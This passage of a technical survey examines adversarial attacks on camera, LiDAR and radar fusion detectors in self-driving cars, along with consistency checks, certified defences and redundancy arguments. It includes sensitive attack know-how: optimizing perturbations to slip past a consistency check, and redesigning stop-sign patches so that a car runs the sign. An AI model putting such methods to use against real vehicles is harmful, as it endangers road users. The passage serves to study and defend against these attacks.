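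*Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a report to the project's funder, concluded that current fusion strategies seem insufficient against adversarial threats. That conclusion is fair when an attacker can reach both sources, but the DAL figures are more encouraging when the attacker can reach only the cameras.

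### Blurred cameras and altered radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models in 2026 and found that they depended heavily on the camera. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth, the distance to each part of the image. The table compares vertical motion blur, one of the strongest image changes, with the most harmful radar change, a 200 percent error in the distance readings. Lower detection scores and higher depth errors mean worse performance.

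| Model | Measure | Camera image blurred | Radar distances altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mean average precision | 0.363 → 0.272 (−25%) | 0.380 → 0.365 (−4%) |
| CRN | mean average precision | 0.473 → 0.354 (−25%) | 0.575 → 0.530 (−8%) |
| RC-PDA | mean depth error | 0.831 → 2.282 (+175%) | 0.884 → 1.069 (+21%) |
| Cam&mmWave | mean depth error | 2.037 → 10.421 (+412%) | 2.037 → 2.307 (+13%) |
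| DORN | mean depth error | 2.384 → 10.325 (+333%) | 2.258 → 2.637 (+17%) |

(The clean values differ between the camera and radar tests for four of the models, so the percentages are safer to compare than the scores.)

The blur may have harmed detection more than the 25 percent figure suggests. Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. At full strength, seven of the eight image changes left RADIANT's precision between 0.270 and 0.272. One would expect such similar scores if the model had missed almost everything in the front view and its remaining score came from the other cameras.

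The radar changes did little because the detection models generally look for objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match one. Most false radar points therefore never reach the final result. But this filter also removes genuine radar points from objects that the camera has missed, so radar has little chance to correct the camera. When the researchers deleted 70 percent of the radar points, CRN's precision fell by only 3 percent, so the model can hardly be relying on radar as a backup.

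The two kinds of change also have no common scale, so nobody can say whether a heavy blur is a larger or smaller attack than a 200 percent distance error. The researchers optimized neither against the models. Zhu and colleagues did optimize their objects, and RRPN, which uses radar to select image regions, was vulnerable mainly through radar, whereas RADIANT and CRN start from the camera.

### Why the weakest source keeps changing

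The toy detector from the start gives a way to sort out these disagreements. In a linear detector, an attack succeeds if

$$\sum_s \varepsilon_s\,\|w_s\|_1 > m$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is how far the attacker may change each number from source $s$, $\|w_s\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights on that source, and $m$ is the margin. In the toy, the camera weights add up to 6 and the LiDAR weights to 4, the margin is 0.9, and both limits are 0.1. Neither source is enough alone. If the attacker may change the camera numbers by 0.16 instead, the camera alone removes 0.96 and the attack no longer needs LiDAR.

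Fusion design affects how much weight each sensor gets. BEVFusion can add image features from anywhere in the picture to its top-down map, but MVX-Net uses only those that match a LiDAR point. Researchers disagree about whether top-down maps make detectors more robust. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) argues that they make detectors less robust, because a map of the whole space contains redundant features that an attacker can corrupt. *SABER* (2025) reads earlier work on camera-only detectors as showing that such maps generally improve robustness against changes to the 2D image.

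Training data also affect how much a model of the same design relies on each sensor. In Tu and colleagues' tests of MMF, the attack worked mainly through image features. Attacking LiDAR as well made it more effective on KITTI but made little difference on XENITH. The two datasets also come from different sensors, so training data may not fully explain the gap between the results.

Two studies conflict over BEVFusion, probably because their attacks had different perturbation limits. In one, a patch on the road severely damaged both versions of the model through the camera. Cui and colleagues found it more vulnerable through LiDAR, but their attack could change only the surface of a traffic cone, which covers few pixels. The road patch measured 5 square metres and lay only 7 metres from the car. The two studies agree on DeepInteraction, which lost most of its confidence in the target when only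 the image of that target changed.

The choice of error metric can make a vulnerable model look safe. When a patch hid the target car from TransFusion, mean average precision for all the other objects went from 0.921 to 0.923. An average over the whole scene would hardly have shown the failure, even though the missing car was driving directly ahead.

It is harder to say whether attacking one sensor is enough against late fusion, because the Purdue researchers discussed it but did not test it. In late fusion, a camera patch can change only the camera's detections, so the outcome depends on how the system weighs them against LiDAR's. *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes the fusion in practical driving systems as not yet thoroughly validated. It presents a first framework for testing that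 fusion in a simulator with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system.

### Models that plan directly from sensor data

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, sometimes without first producing a list of objects. An attacker can then succeed by changing the car's path, without hiding any objects.

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models* (2024) targets driving models that process both images and language. Its method picks out key frames and viewpoints using attention, an estimate of how much each part of the input matters. It then optimizes a perturbation that works across a whole driving scene. The paper reports high effectiveness on several models and describes real-world tests. This is another single-source attack, carried out through images, and it does not show what attacking a second sensor would add.

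The same four-way comparison would apply to an end-to-end model with several sensors, with the error measured as the shift in the car's path. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres free on each side. If an image attack shifts the path by 0.6 metres and a LiDAR attack shifts it by 0.4, the car stays in its lane under either attack alone. If the shifts add up, it crosses the line by 10 centimetres. Measurements on a trained model would be needed to show whether they do.

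### What a second source adds

An attacker who can change two sources can always leave one of them alone. With the same limits on each source, the best multi-source sample therefore can't be worse than the best single-source one:

$$\max_{\delta_c,\,\delta_l} L(\delta_c, \delta_l)\ \ge\ \max\Big(\max_{\delta_c} L(\delta_c, 0),\ \max_{\delta_l} L(0, \delta_l)\Big)$$

This holds for the best possible adversarial samples, but a real search can find weaker ones when it has more variables. Changing another source also takes money and effort, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it could improve on the single-source attack.

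An attack on LiDAR alone sometimes leaves almost nothing for an attack on the camera to add. With 200 false points, MVX-Net missed 99 of 100 cars, so changing the image as well could have hidden at most one more. With 20 false points, changing the image could have hidden up to 61 more. How much a multi-source attack could add against the same model therefore depends on what the attacker can do through LiDAR.

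Attacking several sources together helps most when attacking each one alone leaves the margin intact or nearly intact. EPNet is an example, since changing the roof object's shape helped the attack only once its colours had changed too. DAL may be another, if attacking its LiDAR alone, which was not tested, would have left some detections.

If a late-fusion system keeps every object that any source reports, an attacker has to mislead every source to hide an object, but not for other kinds of attack.

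A multi-source sample can also be useful when changing one source would already fool the detector. A camera patch doesn't change the hidden car's LiDAR points, and false LiDAR points don't remove the car from the image. A separate check that compares the two sources could detect the mismatch, unless the attacker has changed both to match.

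## Consistency checks and certified defences

Defences against these attacks are supported by either experiments or proofs. A consistency check compares data from several sources and raises an alarm if they disagree too much. Researchers test it by running attacks and counting how many it detects, but these tests don't show how well it would detect a better attack. Adversarial training has the same limitation. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

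### Comparing LiDAR with a pair of cameras

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a check for a car with one LiDAR and two cameras. The check compares two maps of disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two camera images. A neural network estimates the first map from the images. For the second, the check projects the LiDAR points into one of the images and converts their distances to disparities. It then looks at how the differences between the maps are distributed over the whole view.

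The second camera makes the comparison much more precise. Zhang and colleagues put the error at about 9 percent of the distance for a leading single-camera method and less than 2 percent for their two-camera network. For a car 20 metres away, those errors are about 1.8 metres and less than 0.4 metres.

Suppose the cameras are 20 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels. An attacker adds false LiDAR points 8 metres ahead on an empty road, in front of a wall 40 metres away. The LiDAR map gives a disparity of 17.5 pixels there and the camera map gives 3.5, so the mismatch is obvious. The frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real car, is harder to detect. If the car is 20 metres away and the points are at 27 metres, the maps differ by 1.8 pixels. If the car is at 50 metres and the points are at 57, the difference is only a third of a pixel.

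Zhang and colleagues simulated two attacks. The first added a block of false LiDAR points, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, 6 to 10 metres ahead of the vehicle. This made a LiDAR-only detector report an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 scenes. The second added a bright spot about as tall as the image or taller to the camera data, which lowered a camera network's average precision for cars from 84.6 to 61.5 percent. The abstract describes the check as effective on real data but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay.

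Both attacks are large. The block would contain about 2,400 false points at a distance of 8 metres, with pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. The frustum attack needed only about 60 points, which a check of the whole view could easily miss.

The car also can't determine from an alarm alone which sensor to distrust. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with one LiDAR and $n$ cameras, their method can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors. With only two cameras, it can detect an attack but can't identify the source.

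### False alarms and delay

The check needs a threshold for how much disagreement is normal. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), a thesis that describes the same detector, sets this threshold in advance from the disagreement scores of data without attacks. If 1 in 1,000 attack-free frames exceeds the threshold, a system running at ten frames per second would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The system could reduce false alarms by waiting for three suspicious frames in a row, which takes another 0.2 seconds, or about 2 metres of travel at 25 miles per hour. This helps less when the cause of the error persists across frames, as fog does.

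Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors to mislead LiDAR, gives the example of a real obstacle in low light that LiDAR detects and the camera misses. A simple consistency check would discard the obstacle as false. The paper suggests adding a thermal camera, which would show only the background temperature where LiDAR reports a false object.

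*RACF* (2026) avoids an all-or-nothing alarm. It corrects a camera's distance estimate $d$ gradually as it departs from the LiDAR distance $\ell$, using the weight

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{|d-\ell| - \tau_{\text{low}}}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)^{\gamma}$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the correction grows. With thresholds of 1 and 3 metres and $\gamma = 1$, a disagreement of 0.8 metres changes nothing, while at 2 metres the output is halfway between the original and the corrected distance. An attacker who knows the lower threshold can therefore shift the camera's estimate by up to a metre for free. The shift can't build up over time, as it did in the tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues tested, because the comparison with LiDAR starts afresh at each moment. To go further unnoticed, the attacker would have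 to shift the LiDAR distance as well.

Consistency checks must also be fast. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *PhyScout* that industry guidelines ask a driving system to respond within 100 milliseconds, but earlier image-based checks needed hundreds. Their method tracks distinctive points from one camera image to the next. It predicts where each point should appear, given the car's estimated movement, and compares the prediction with the new image and with the detected objects. They report that it detected all the spoofing attacks they tried in under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, in tests that included a simulator running Baidu Apollo 7.0 and a physical vehicle.

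Some detectors look for inconsistencies over time within a single source. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reported detecting more than 98 percent of false cars on average by checking whether objects move plausibly between LiDAR frames. This method needs no camera, but an attacker can respond by making the false car move plausibly.

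### When both sources miss the same object

A system can also compare the final lists of detections from each source. In the earlier example, where two attacks are made separately and succeed independently, the lists differ in 46 of 100 scenes because exactly one source misses the car. In another 42 scenes both sources miss it, so the lists match. If the two attacks succeed in the same scenes as often as possible, the lists differ in only 10 scenes.

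The deformed cone that Cao and colleagues designed in 2021 is the extreme case. Both networks missed it in all 100 recorded scenes, so the lists never disagreed about it. Comparing the depth maps wouldn't help either, because the cone is a real object and the cameras and LiDAR both measure its surface at about the right distance. The error arises only when the networks interpret the data.

A check could still catch this mistake by comparing the measurements with the detections. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a similar check, which sorts LiDAR points into grid cells and tests whether the reported objects match the occupied cells. A cone missing from the list would leave occupied cells that match no reported object. However, the monitor must tolerate some sensor noise to keep false alarms rare, which limits how sensitive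 the grid can be.

Another option is a detector that doesn't use a neural network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an existing LiDAR algorithm of this kind and derives strict bounds on what it can detect. Engineers can use these bounds to work out what kind of LiDAR would meet a given safety standard. An object whose shape confuses a network may have no special effect on such an algorithm, as long as the object returns enough points. The analysis can't make up for missing points, however, so an attack that removes the LiDAR echo remains a threat.

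### Voting on random parts of the data

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves how many elements of each source, such as pixels or LiDAR points, an attacker can change without affecting the result. The method gives a network a small random selection of elements from each source and has it make a prediction. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common prediction. If the attacker changes only a few elements, most selections will contain none of them.

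Suppose source $i$ has $n_i$ elements, of which the method keeps $k_i$ and the attacker changes $r_i$. The share of possible selections that contain no changed element is

$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning prediction's share of the vote, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the theorem says that the attacker cannot change the winner if

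$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-\rho)$$

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which every affected selection switches from the winner to the runner-up and so narrows the gap between them by two votes.

In a small example, an image and a depth map have 100 elements each. The method keeps 5 elements of the image and 2 of the depth map in each selection, and the network's vote is at least 60 percent for "road" and at most 40 percent for "not road". An attacker changes 1 element of the image and 2 of the depth map. About 91.2 percent of the selections contain none of the three, so the attack can reduce the lead by at most 17.6 percentage points. The lead is at least 20 points, so "road" is certain to win. If the attacker changes a third element of the depth map, the possible reduction rises to 21.3 points and the guarantee no longer holds, although the attack may still fail.

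Wang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI Road, where a network labels each pixel of a camera image as road or not road, using a depth image as the second source. Each image has 465,750 pixels. The method kept 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image, and took 100 votes. They compared the method with randomized ablation, an earlier certified method for single images, which they extended to two sources by drawing 10,000 pixels from the two images combined.

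On the 58 test images, MMCert guaranteed higher pixel accuracy, F-score (a measure that combines missed and false road pixels) and IoU than randomized ablation for every combination of changes tested. The paper plots these results without stating the values, but it gives numbers for a second task, recognizing emotions from video and sound. When an attacker could change 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40 percent of the samples, while randomized ablation guaranteed none. When the attacker could change 10 of each, MMCert also guaranteed none.

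By my arithmetic from the road test's settings, the guarantee could cover attacks that change up to roughly 20 pixels in each image. If an attacker changes 32, slightly more than half of the selections contain a changed pixel, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a guarantee. The practical limit is lower because the method estimates vote shares from only 100 votes and has to allow for error in 465,750 decisions at once.

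That is far too few pixels to cover a new object on the road. In a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a cone 1 metre tall and 7 metres away is 100 pixels tall. If its average width is 20 centimetres, it covers 2,000 pixels.

The guarantee also depends on how well the defender anticipates the attack. It is stronger when the method keeps fewer elements from the source the attacker can change more. If an attacker changes 5 camera pixels and 20 depth pixels, 87 percent of the selections are unaffected with the road test's setting of 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, compared with 76 percent when the method keeps 5,000 of each. Wang and colleagues switched to 4,000 camera pixels and 6,000 depth pixels for attackers who could change more of the camera image, but a car would have to use one setting before anyone knows which attack is coming.

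For fairness, the comparison used settings at which both methods were about equally accurate without an attack. It doesn't show how much accuracy either method loses compared with a network that receives whole images. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of votes. If one prediction takes 20 milliseconds, 100 predictions in sequence take 2 seconds, and a car at 25 miles per hour travels 22 metres in that time. Running the predictions in parallel would save time but require much more hardware.

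### Certifying a car that turns or moves

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies fusion detectors against an attacker who can turn the car ahead or move it nearer or farther away. Either change may alter thousands of pixels and LiDAR points at once, but only the angle or the distance varies, so the method can cover the whole range in small steps.

At each step, COMMIT adds random noise to the image and the point cloud many times and takes the median of the detector's outputs. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which makes the output change only gradually as the input changes. Let $M_c$ and $M_l$ be the largest differences in the camera and LiDAR data between any angle in the range and the nearest tested one, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_l$ the amounts of noise. The median confidence at any angle is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all tested angles, of the percentile

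$$\underline{q} = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_c^2}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{M_l^2}{\sigma_l^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and $\underline{q}$ is about 0.31. If the 31st percentile of the confidence is above 0.8 at every tested angle, the median is above 0.8 at every angle in between as well.

The proof relies on the assumption that, within a very small step, the data differ most between the two ends. Huang and colleagues checked this on examples but could not prove it. The certificates hold with 95 percent confidence because the method estimates the percentiles from samples.

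COMMIT tested two fusion detectors and two single-source detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. Without changes, all four found every car and placed its box accurately. The table gives the share of scenes in which COMMIT could guarantee a confidence above 0.8 ("found") or an IoU above 0.5 ("accurate box").

| Detector | Sources | Turned by up to 30°: found | Turned by up to 30°: accurate box | 10 to 15 m ahead: found | 10 to 15 m ahead: accurate box |
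|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | camera, LiDAR | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | camera, LiDAR | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight 100 percent certified detection and 53 percent certified IoU for turned cars, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second for CLOCs. The results only partly support their conclusion that fusion models are more robust than single-source models. CLOCs has a higher certified detection rate than the camera-only MonoCon for turns of up to 10 degrees (88.7 percent compared with 75.8), but a lower rate for turns of up to 30 degrees. FocalsConv's certified detection rate is 54.8 percent for distances of 10 to 11 metres, but it falls to zero when the range extends to 13 metres or more.

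Attacks can fail even when the certified rate is zero. When the car turned by at most 10 degrees, no angle that the researchers tried made FocalsConv's smoothed box inaccurate, yet the certified rate was 0 percent. The true worst case lies between the certified and tested results. For the same small turns, smoothing lowered the share of scenes in which CLOCs found the car from 100 to 88.7 percent, but for turns of up to 30 degrees it raised the share from 3.2 to 50 percent.

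Certifying one scene for rotation took 600,000 noisy samples, 1,000 for each of 600 steps. At 20 milliseconds per sample, this would take more than three hours. Huang and colleagues point out that certification happens before the car is on the road, although a smoothed detector must still process several noisy copies of each frame while the car is driving. Their images measured only 64 by 87 pixels, so full-size images would probably need more computation.

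COMMIT's guarantee covers a known car at different angles or distances, but not a textured object on that car's roof, because no rotation or shift of the original car produces the same data. MMCert allows arbitrary changes, but only to a few elements of the input. Neither method attempts to certify a system against arbitrary new objects, which would require researchers to define the set of possible shapes, materials and positions and then bound the detector's output over the whole set.

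Later work has extended certification mainly outside driving. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a single certificate for simultaneous changes to text and images, and tested it on filters for unsafe content. Certifying a whole system that fuses several kinds of input is still challenging, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

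### Attacks designed around the defence

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can include it in the optimization. If $E$ is the check's disagreement score and $\theta$ its threshold, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta_c,\,\delta_l}\ L_{\text{attack}}(x_c+\delta_c,\ x_l+\delta_l) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ E(x_c+\delta_c,\ x_l+\delta_l) - \theta\big)$$

The second term is zero until the disagreement is large enough to raise an alarm. It limits an attacker who edits the two sources separately, but hardly restricts one who uses a physical object, since both sensors measure the same surface. It restricts coordinated false signals more than physical objects but less than separate edits. The phantom that Khan and Hasan simulated has a matching image and point cloud, but to pass a check with two cameras it would have to appear in both images with the right disparity, about 4.7 pixels at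 30 metres in the example above.

Few defences have been tested against attacks of this kind. *That Person Moves Like A Car* presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. It detected 99 percent of adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If that rate applies to each tracked object, a car that passes 200 objects in an hour would have about ten false alarms. PercepGuard also needs an object with a label and a track, so it can't detect an attack that hides the object completely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also reported in *PhySense* that their consistency-based defence was resilient to adaptive attacks, and they tested it in real driving, mainly on camera data.

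The evidence is thinner for checks that compare cameras with LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues did not optimize their block of false points and bright spot to avoid their check. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* says only that the evidence "suggests" that the frustum attack would evade LIFE, which compares the two sources directly. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed using disagreement between camera and radar to decide how far to trust each. Their method would also use predictions from earlier frames when the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists another 2026 defence, by El-Fatyany, that screens the inputs of fusion detectors and was evaluated on nuScenes and KITTI.

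## From a fooled detector to an unsafe vehicle

Studies of attacks and defences mostly score a detector frame by frame, but a car hits an object only if it fails to detect the object until it is too late to stop. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, asked whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and answered that an error should count only if it could lead to a safety incident, such as a crash.

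### What happens after a missed detection

A tracker can keep following an object through short gaps in detection because it deletes a track only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* gives two examples. The open-source system Autoware.AI starts a track after three detections and deletes it after five misses, while a tracker from a research paper deletes a track after 40 misses. At ten frames per second, five misses take half a second and 40 take four seconds. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding an object in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of hiding it in all of the next five frames is 59 percent, but the chance for the next 40 is only 1.5 percent.

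Whether a late detection helps depends on the remaining distance. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, not counting the distance it travels before braking. At 35 miles per hour, that is about 20 metres at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and 36 metres at 3.4. A car that first detects an obstacle 25 metres ahead can stop in time only at the higher deceleration.

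The planner may also make the error harmless. Missing a parked car beside the road often doesn't change the planned path. A stored map can supply a stop line or traffic sign that the camera has missed. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, lists its maps among the ways it makes failures rarer. But a map won't contain a cone that someone put on the road this morning. A separate emergency brake may still stop the car if the attack doesn't also mislead the brake's sensors.

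These protections work less well against false objects. A tracker that accepts an object after three detections can pass a brief false object to the planner. In the test of stereo cameras, a false object that lasted half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

The 2023 study tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. The researchers printed full-size signs with three kinds of attack pattern and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. They tested five pairings of these patterns with four camera detectors and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the detector had missed it in the filmed tests. The rest of the simulated driving system consisted of a tracker,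 a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers.

The attacks hid the sign 5 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the pairing, when averaged over the distances. The car still stopped in all ten runs for each pairing at each speed (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

The attacks mostly worked at distances that mattered little for braking. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance was about 15 metres. Under one attack, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake. The 71 percent average also overstates the attack's success. It is for YOLOv2, which never detected even the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and it counts all those distances as successes for the attack.

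The researchers then redesigned the attacks to sample each sign width in proportion to how often it appears as a car approaches. The sign's width in the image, $s$ pixels, is inversely proportional to its distance. At constant speed, the camera records the same number of frames for every metre, so the share of frames in which the sign has width $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. A width of 50 pixels is therefore four times as common as a width of 100. Earlier attacks had sampled all widths equally, which gave too much weight to close views. The redesigned attacks also covered only the distances from the first possible detection down to the braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign any closer can't stop in time.

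With both changes, the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the share rose from none of ten runs to all ten. At 25 miles per hour, it reached only one in ten, even after a further improvement to the attack. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where the sign is large in the image.

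The original result of zero also depended on how hard the car braked. With Autoware.AI's tracker settings and gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the unmodified attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in half the runs at 35 miles per hour. The result did not hold for pedestrians either. An existing attack printed on a shirt caused collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs without redesign, and in 82 percent after it was redesigned.

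All of these rates come from a simulation that dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. If an attack hides a sign in half the frames independently, the chance that the detector misses it in five consecutive frames is 3 percent. But if the attack hides the sign in all five frames on half of the approaches, the chance is 50 percent. Real misses probably come in runs, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' strength.

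### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues examined how far such successes generalize by testing four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not disclose which result belonged to which model. Since they had no access to the cars' networks, they built the attacks using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

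Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, including one car that recognized both. Three attack methods, two public detectors and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests. The team repeated each test three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Only 2 of the 30 tests (6.7 percent) succeeded, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent. In both successful tests, the attack hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed against all four cars.

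The researchers also found that three of the four car models keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three models still acted as if the sign were there. One brief detection is therefore enough to defeat a hiding attack or to make a false sign succeed.

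If the approach consists of $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability $x$, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign shown}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign succeeds 3 percent of the time and showing a false one succeeds 97 percent. When Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements on public detectors, the strongest hiding attack's success rate fell from 87 to 45 percent. The rates for the other two fell from 57 to 7 percent and from 48 to 5 percent.

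Like the 2023 simulation, the formula assumes that outcomes are independent, which may make hiding look harder than it is. In the tests on real cars, each combination either worked all three times or never, which suggests that the outcomes are correlated.

Memory also can't explain the whole result. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that failed to show the stop sign had it. The differences between the commercial networks and the public detectors probably matter at least as much. The low speed also made hiding the sign harder, because a car at 5 miles per hour records five times as many frames of the approach as one at 25.

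### What carries over to several sensors

Both studies attacked only cameras, so their success rates are weak evidence about a car that also uses LiDAR or radar. Timing still matters for such a car. If it accepts a detection from any source, an attack has to hide the object from every source throughout the stretch before the braking distance. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding an obstacle from the camera in each of five periods, and the same chance for LiDAR. If all ten outcomes are independent, the obstacle has a 35 percent chance of staying hidden from both sensors in all five periods, compared with 59 percent for the camera alone. However, the outcomes need not be independent. In the simulated drives with the MSF-ADV cone, neither network detected the cone in any frame.

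Remembering earlier detections works less well for obstacles than for signs, because a pedestrian or a stopped car may move. A system that remembered every obstacle until it had passed the spot would brake for obstacles that were no longer there. Additional sensors, however, add less protection for signs than for obstacles, because LiDAR and radar provide little information about what is printed on a sign.

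Transfer should be harder against a fused system when the attacker needs to fool an unknown network for each source, but neither study tested this.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The usual numerical argument for using several sensors is based on multiplying their miss rates. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. This result doesn't hold if a single cause can make both sensors miss, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

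Let $p$ be the miss rate of each source and $q$ the share of encounters that contain a cause defeating both. If the remaining misses are independent, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q + \frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q}$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000 and $q$ is one in 10,000, the first term is 100 per million and the second is about 0.8 per million. About one obstacle in 10,000 therefore goes undetected by both sources, roughly 100 times the rate given by multiplying their individual miss rates.

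| Encounters with a shared cause | Both sources miss, per million encounters | Compared with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.0 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100.8 | 101 times |

Even in the last row, nine tenths of each source's misses are unrelated to the shared cause. Making those misses ten times rarer would lower the joint rate only from 100.8 to 100.0 per million, so better sensors barely help unless they also remove the shared cause.

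Testing each source separately would not reveal the problem either, because each still misses one obstacle in 1,000. A test of 10,000 encounters would produce about ten misses per source, enough to estimate each rate roughly, but there is a 37 percent chance that the shared cause would not occur in any of them.

### Mobileye's argument for redundancy

Mobileye multiplies failure probabilities to argue for its own design, in which one subsystem drives with cameras alone and another with radar and LiDAR. It says that separating the sensors makes the subsystems more independent, so the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it.

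For the same design, Weast calculated that if each subsystem has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate the first rate in a few months, but demonstrating the second by driving would be impractical. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that separate subsystems need tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early.

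The calculation assumes that each subsystem can drive safely without the other, that their dangerous failures are independent, and that the validation data contain the conditions the car will later meet. Multiplying hourly probabilities is conservative, however, because it gives the chance that both subsystems fail within the same hour, which is higher than the chance that two brief failures coincide.

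The best defence of the argument is that it doesn't need full independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's reasoning formally, assumes only that for any two subsystems

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,p_1\,p_2$$

where $c$ limits how strongly the failures may go together. Full independence means $c = 1$, and the last row of the table corresponds to a $c$ of about 100. The paper proposes three subsystems and a majority vote. A dangerous miss then requires at least two of them to fail, so with equal failure rates $p$ its probability is at most $3cp^2$.

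The paper's target is one at-fault accident per billion hours. To meet it, each subsystem may fail once in about 55,000 hours if $c = 1$, or once in about 550,000 hours if $c = 100$. A hundredfold increase in dependence therefore makes the requirement for each subsystem only ten times stricter. This answers the common-cause objection well, as long as engineers can show that $c$ is moderate.

Showing that is difficult, because measuring $c$ means counting how often the subsystems fail together. If they do so once in 100 million hours, measuring the rate takes hundreds of millions of hours of testing, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can instead look for likely shared causes, such as fog, and test those deliberately. Mobileye also builds some functions twice within a subsystem. For example, it recognizes vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between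 cameras, so a mistake in one method need not affect the other.

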